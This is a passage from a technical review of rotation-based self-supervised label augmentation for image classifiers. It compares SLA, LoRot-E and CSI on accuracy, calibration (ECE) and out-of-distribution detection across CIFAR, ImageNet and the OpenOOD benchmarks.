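| CIFAR-100, LDAM-DRW | 42.04 | 45.53 | 45.82 | 46.48 |

LoRot-E was more accurate than SLA+SD in three of the four settings. In the fourth, CIFAR-100 with ordinary training, SLA+SD was more accurate by 1.43 points. Moon and colleagues left that comparison out of their tables.

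On ImageNet, LoRot-E reached 77.72% accuracy and SLA+SD reached 76.17%, but from different baselines. Moon and colleagues trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training set) and had a baseline of 76.32%, while Lee and colleagues trained for about 90 and had a baseline of 75.16%. LoRot-E therefore gained 1.40 points and SLA+SD gained 1.01, a difference of 0.39 points, compared with 1.55 points between the final accuracies.

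The same experiment bears on SLA's explanation that rotation harms accuracy by forcing invariance. When Moon and colleagues used whole-picture rotation as ordinary augmentation, accuracy fell from 95.01% to 92.76% on CIFAR-10 but rose slightly on ImageNet, from 76.32% to 76.42%, so forced invariance evidently isn't always harmful.

Moon and colleagues also object that label augmentation needs every transformation of an image at both training and test time. This is true of training as Lee and colleagues set it up, but at test time it is true only of aggregated inference. SLA+SD, the version Moon and colleagues tested, needs only one image at test time.

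### Calibration in related methods

The nearest calibration evidence comes from methods that also teach a network about transformations, but without joint labels. In *Label Augmentation for Neural Networks Robustness*, Amerehi and Healy (2024) add one output for each transformation to the class outputs. Ten classes and three transformations therefore need 13 outputs, whereas joint labels would need 40, because each class would be paired with each transformation and with the unaltered picture. For a noisy picture of a horse, the target is 90–95% "horse" and 5–10% "noise". At test time, they drop the transformation outputs and apply softmax to the class scores alone.

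They trained a Wide ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with seven combinations of noise, brightness adjustment and colour changes. Standard training had an ECE of 6.33%. Adding the altered pictures under ordinary labels raised it to between 8.03% and 8.61%, while the extended labels lowered it to between 5.23% and 6.22%. Classification error also rose in all seven cases with ordinary labels, and fell in six of seven with extended ones. Similarly, in the accuracy results for SLA, rotated pictures reduced accuracy under shared labels but not under separate ones. These results make a calibration benefit from SLA more plausible, but the experiment differed from SLA in using softened targets and transformations meant to preserve the class.

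Amerehi and Healy also averaged results over five types of network. With AugMix, which mixes several randomly distorted versions of a picture, average ECE on CIFAR-10 was 5.09% with ordinary labels and 4.14% with extended labels. On CIFAR-100 it was 14.54% and 11.84%. The CIFAR-10 networks were slightly less accurate with extended labels, so better calibration did not depend on better accuracy. AutoAugment, which uses ordinary labels, had a lower ECE than any of the extended-label methods, at 3.47% on CIFAR-10 and 10.38% on CIFAR-100.

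Bui and Maifeld-Carucci (2022), in *Benchmark for Uncertainty & Robustness in Self-Supervised Learning*, measured calibration with a separate rotation task, which Hendrycks and colleagues had not done. Bui and Maifeld-Carucci used eight angles instead of four and averaged the results of ten runs. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of photographs similar to CIFAR-10, and the sets ending in "-C" contain corrupted images. All figures are percentages.

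| Test set | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, rotation | ECE, baseline | ECE, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.85 | 89.33 | 11.15 | 8.20 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 76.05 | 78.92 | 19.93 | 15.84 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 66.22 | 64.40 | 28.58 | 27.25 |
| MNIST | 98.87 | 98.83 | 1.07 | 1.19 |
| MNIST-C | 77.64 | 69.28 | 17.59 | 20.85 |

Rotation prediction improved calibration on photographs and worsened it on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy fell while calibration improved. The CIFAR-10 baseline was weak, with 86.85% accuracy compared with the 92.39% that Lee and colleagues got from a much smaller network. A stronger baseline might have left less room for improvement.

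Other self-supervised tasks had very different effects in the same benchmark. Predicting the relative position of patches raised the ECE on CIFAR-10 to 24.14%, so adding a self-supervised task doesn't always improve calibration.

*Learning by Seeing More Classes* constructs additional classes from the known ones, and its abstract reports less overconfidence, better calibration and better OOD detection. This method is closer to the idea behind SLA, but the results are not for SLA itself.

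### Calibrating an SLA classifier

Anyone who needs reliable confidence from SLA can measure how reliable its confidence is on held-out labelled images, then correct it. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models to find out which corrections still work when the data change, for instance when a hospital uses a different scanner. They did not test SLA, but most of their advice doesn't depend on how the labels were built.

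Models fine-tuned from large pre-trained networks were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch. For a single model, the most reliable correction under shift was to choose the temperature using the usual held-out pictures plus about 10% as many unrelated ones, such as photographs of textures, but this often made calibration worse on familiar data. Without any correction after training, combining label smoothing, which softens the training targets, with a penalty on overconfident predictions worked best. After a correction, no special training loss consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy, the loss SLA uses.

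Roschewitz and colleagues found that calibrating each model in an ensemble before combining the models' predictions worked better under dataset shift than calibrating the combined prediction. In SLA's aggregated inference, the order matters only if each rotation has its own temperature. With a shared temperature T, dividing the four scores by T and then averaging them gives the same result as averaging them first. The extra classifier in SLA+SD produces different scores from the joint classifier, so it needs its own temperature.

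## How CSI reused joint labels to improve calibration

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) combined SLA's joint labels with contrastive learning in *CSI*, whose main aim was OOD detection. In a broader-impact statement, they call OOD detection "an essential ingredient for building safe and reliable intelligent systems" and cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and others, 2016), which lists robustness to unfamiliar conditions as one of five research problems. Tack and colleagues give medical diagnosis and autonomous driving as examples of where detecting outliers matters for human safety.

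CSI has a labelled and an unlabelled form. Only the labelled form uses joint labels, because the unlabelled form works without class labels. All the ECE figures are for the labelled form.

### Contrastive learning and unlabelled CSI

Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar features to pictures that count as the same, and dissimilar features to pictures that count as different. CSI builds on SimCLR, the method that Lee and colleagues used for pre-training. SimCLR makes two random versions of every picture in a batch by cropping, mirroring and changing colours. The two versions of one picture count as the same, and everything else in the batch counts as different, so two photographs of different cats are "different". The loss for one picture is

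loss = −log [ exp(s⁺ / τ) / Σ exp(s / τ) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity between two lists of features, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, and s⁺ is the picture's similarity to its own second version. The sum runs over all the other pictures in the batch, including that second version, and τ is a constant, usually 0.5 in CSI. With τ at 0.5, if a picture has a similarity of 0.9 to its second version and 0.1 to each of two other pictures, the loss is 0.34.

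SimCLR normally leaves rotation out of its random changes, because treating a rotated copy as the same picture can make the features worse. Tack and colleagues instead add copies turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees to the batch and treat them as different from the upright original. In the example, a rotated copy with a similarity of 0.8 would raise the loss from 0.34 to 0.80, so training pushes the original and the copy apart. The idea is that a rotated picture can stand in for an unfamiliar one, so a network that learns to separate the two will also be better at detecting pictures that really are unfamiliar. They also train a linear classifier to predict the angle, and add its cross-entropy to the contrastive loss with equal weight.

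To decide whether a test picture is familiar, the program finds the most similar training picture and computes

score = (similarity to that picture) × (length of the test picture's feature list)

The length of a feature vector is the square root of the sum of its squared features, and it tends to be greater for familiar pictures. Tack and colleagues suspect this is because increasing the length is an easy way for training to bring two versions of a picture closer in direction. CSI computes the score for all four rotations of the test picture, comparing each with training pictures turned by the same angle. It then adds the angle classifier's scores for the correct angles and averages the result over several random crops.

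In the main test, the network trained on a single CIFAR-10 class and had to recognise the other nine as unfamiliar. Its average AUROC was 94.3%, compared with 90.1% for the best earlier method. Training on one class involves no joint labels, so this result is not evidence about SLA. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) summarises this one-class form of CSI.

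### Labelled CSI

Supervised contrastive learning treats all images of the same class as matches. Labelled CSI also requires them to have the same rotation. Training pulls an upright cat towards other upright cats and pushes it away from dogs and from cats rotated by 90°, including its own rotated copy. Tack and colleagues cite SLA for these joint labels of class and rotation. The labels already distinguish the angles, so they leave out the separate angle classifier.

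CSI then trains two linear classifiers on the learned features. The first predicts only the class from one unrotated image, and this gives the results for plain CSI. The second predicts joint labels, and the code averages its scores over the four rotations using the same formula as SLA's aggregated inference, though the CSI paper doesn't cite SLA for it.

Labelled CSI differs from SLA in how it trains the network. SLA trains the whole network with cross-entropy on the joint labels, while labelled CSI learns its features with the contrastive loss for 700 epochs and uses cross-entropy only for the final linear layer. *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) later used the same two steps to train networks that learn new classes in stages.

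### Accuracy, calibration and OOD detection

The table compares labelled CSI with two baselines, all using ResNet-18. ImageNet-30 is a 30-class subset of ImageNet. Each AUROC figure is an average over unfamiliar test sets, seven for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet-30, with the classifier's confidence as the detection score. All figures are percentages.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 AUROC | ImageNet-30 accuracy | ImageNet-30 ECE | ImageNet-30 AUROC |
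|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.0 | 6.44 | 86.2 | 94.3 | 5.08 | 90.1 |
| Supervised contrastive | 93.8 | 5.56 | 89.7 | 96.9 | 3.12 | 90.2 |
| CSI | 94.8 | 4.40 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 2.61 | 93.6 |
| CSI with averaging | 96.1 | 3.50 | 93.3 | 97.8 | 2.19 | 95.0 |

The CIFAR-10 figures are averages of five runs, and the ECE varied by only 0.1 to 0.2 points between runs, so those differences are not due to chance. The ImageNet-30 figures come from one run and 3,000 test images. With that many images, an accuracy near 97% has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the drop in ECE from 3.12% to 2.61% is weak evidence by itself.

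On CIFAR-10, switching from cross-entropy to CSI with averaging raised accuracy by 3.1 points and lowered the ECE by almost the same amount, 2.94. The gap between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed the ECE, so the average confidence of the four classifiers was at most 99.4%, 99.4%, 99.2% and 99.6%. If they were overconfident at every level of confidence, as such networks usually are, these were their actual averages. In that case, CSI was right more often than the cross-entropy classifier but about as confident, so it hadn't learned to be more cautious. Temperature scaling would probably reduce all four ECEs and might make CSI's advantage much smaller. Tack and colleagues note that it can be combined with CSI, but they don't report the result.

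The OOD results are harder to explain by accuracy alone. On ImageNet-30, supervised contrastive learning and CSI had nearly the same accuracy, but CSI had a higher AUROC on all eight test sets. The largest gain was on photographs of birds, from 86.3% to 93.4%.

On CIFAR-10, CSI without averaging beat supervised contrastive learning on six of the seven test sets. The exception was SVHN, where CSI had an AUROC of 96.5% and supervised contrastive learning had 97.3%. Averaging raised CSI's AUROC there to 97.9%.

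Two of the other CIFAR-10 test sets make the gain look larger than it is. The original LSUN and ImageNet images contain traces of faulty resizing, and Tack and colleagues could detect these images without a neural network. A simple measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ reached an AUROC of 95.7% on LSUN and 90.5% on ImageNet, but only 44.1% and 52.8% on corrected versions, which is close to guessing. CSI without averaging improved on supervised contrastive learning by 3.5 and 4.8 points on the faulty sets, but by only 0.5 and 1.9 points on the corrected ones.

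### How much of the gain comes from joint labels

Supervised contrastive learning is the closest comparison for CSI without averaging. Both methods use a contrastive loss and predict the class from one upright image with a linear classifier. The main difference is that CSI learns its features from joint labels. Its ECE on CIFAR-10 was 1.16 points lower.

However, CSI also does more training. The instructions that Tack and colleagues published with their code set a total batch size of 512 for both methods, which for CSI includes the rotated copies. Over the same number of epochs, CSI processes four times as many images and takes four times as many training steps. The paper doesn't include a supervised contrastive model trained for four times as long, or one trained on rotated copies with their ordinary class labels. Some of the 1.16 points could come from the extra training.

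The averaging step lowered the ECE by another 0.90 points, but it also replaced the class-only classifier with the joint-label classifier. Tack and colleagues don't report results for the joint-label classifier on a single upright picture, which SLA calls single inference, so the drop can't be credited to averaging alone.

The experiments cover cross-entropy with class labels, contrastive learning with class labels and contrastive learning with joint labels. The most important missing model is SLA itself, which uses cross-entropy with joint labels. Without it, we can't tell whether joint labels improve calibration under ordinary training or only when the model learns its features with a contrastive loss.

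Aggregated inference raised SLA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about two points, which is some reason to expect better calibration there. If average confidence stayed near 99%, ECE would fall by about the same amount, but averaging may change the confidence too.

### When should a rotated copy count as different?

Tack and colleagues tested the role of rotation in the one-class CIFAR-10 experiment, again without class labels. Plain SimCLR, which uses no rotation, had an AUROC of 87.9%. Training it to treat rotated copies of a picture as the same lowered the AUROC to 76.5%, while training it to treat them as different raised it to 94.3%. They repeated the test with five other transformations. The last column of the table shows how well plain SimCLR distinguishes transformed pictures from untransformed ones, also as an AUROC in per cent.

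| Transformation | Counted as the same | Counted as different | Distinguishable from originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 76.5 | 94.3 | 85.2 |
| Shuffled patches | 73.1 | 90.7 | 83.8 |
| Noise | 85.5 | 89.3 | 74.4 |
| Blur | 88.0 | 89.2 | 76.0 |
| Blanked-out square | 84.3 | 88.5 | 79.5 |
| Edge outlines | 85.0 | 88.3 | 69.2 |

Treating transformed copies as different from the original images worked better than treating them as the same in all six cases. Rotating images and shuffling their patches change them most and also made the largest difference to detection. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' explanation of why ordinary rotation augmentation lowers accuracy.

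The 94.3% is for the full method. Treating rotated copies as different without the angle classifier gave 91.6%, and using the angle classifier without contrastive learning gave 88.6%. CSI improved detection but not classification. Tack and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features learned without labels from all of CIFAR-10, and its accuracy was 90.48% with SimCLR and 90.19% with CSI.

Rotation is a poor choice for pictures with no natural upright. Tack and colleagues treated a collection of textures as familiar and photographs of textiles as unfamiliar. CSI with rotation did worse than plain SimCLR, because a rotated texture still looks like an ordinary texture. CSI with added noise did better. Steel surfaces and aerial photographs also have no natural upright, which matters because factory inspection is one of the main uses of outlier detection. In the published NeurIPS reviews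 of *CSI* (2020), one reviewer doubted that rotation would be enough for real datasets, and another complained that the paper doesn't clearly explain why such transformations help.

The right way to treat rotated copies may differ even between pictures in the same dataset. In *Rethinking Rotation in Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues argue that a rotated copy should count as the same as the original when the object can appear at any angle, and as different when the object has a clear upright orientation. To sort the pictures without human labels, they train a network to predict the rotation and use entropy to measure its uncertainty. The entropy is 1.39, the maximum, if the network gives each of the four angles 25%, and 0.17 if it gives one angle 97% and the others 1% each. Pictures whose entropy averages above about 0.89 over their four rotated copies count as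 having no clear upright orientation.

Miyai and colleagues tried this with SimCLR and a similar method on CIFAR-100 and tiny-ImageNet. They report that it improved the learned features, whereas applying one rule to every picture could make them worse. They were interested in general-purpose features, so their results don't show whether it would improve calibration. SLA and labelled CSI both use one rule for every picture.

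### CSI in later benchmarks

CSI performed much worse when other researchers compared it with newer methods. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested about 40 methods for detecting unfamiliar pictures, all under the same conditions. It distinguishes near-OOD pictures, which show other kinds of object, from far-OOD pictures, such as digits, textures and scenes. *RankOOD* (2026) still uses the CSI results from *OpenOOD v1.5* as a baseline. The table gives near-OOD AUROC and ordinary classification accuracy, in per cent.

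| Method | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, raw confidence | 88.03 | 95.06 | 80.27 | 77.25 |
| CSI | 89.51 | 91.16 | 71.45 | 61.60 |
| Separate rotation task | 92.68 | 95.35 | 76.43 | 76.03 |

On CIFAR-10, CSI detected unfamiliar pictures slightly better than raw confidence but was 3.9 points less accurate at classification. On CIFAR-100 it was worse at both, with a far-OOD AUROC of 66.31% against 77.76% for raw confidence. CSI came last on CIFAR-100 for both near-OOD and far-OOD pictures among the nine methods in *RankOOD* that change training without using example outliers.

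These figures may understate what CSI can do. CSI reached 91.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark, but Tack and colleagues reported 94.8% with the same type of network and without averaging. The benchmark's version was therefore probably trained differently or for less time. The CIFAR-100 result is harder to dismiss because the CSI paper has no labelled CIFAR-100 experiment to compare it with.

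The separate rotation task, which also beat SLA+SD in Moon and colleagues' direct test, did better than CSI on both datasets and is simpler to train. But it did worse than raw confidence on CIFAR-100, and Zhang and colleagues found that no method was consistently best. They measured detection and accuracy but not ECE, so their benchmark doesn't test CSI's calibration results. They also lacked the computing power to train CSI on ImageNet, so they have no results for it there.
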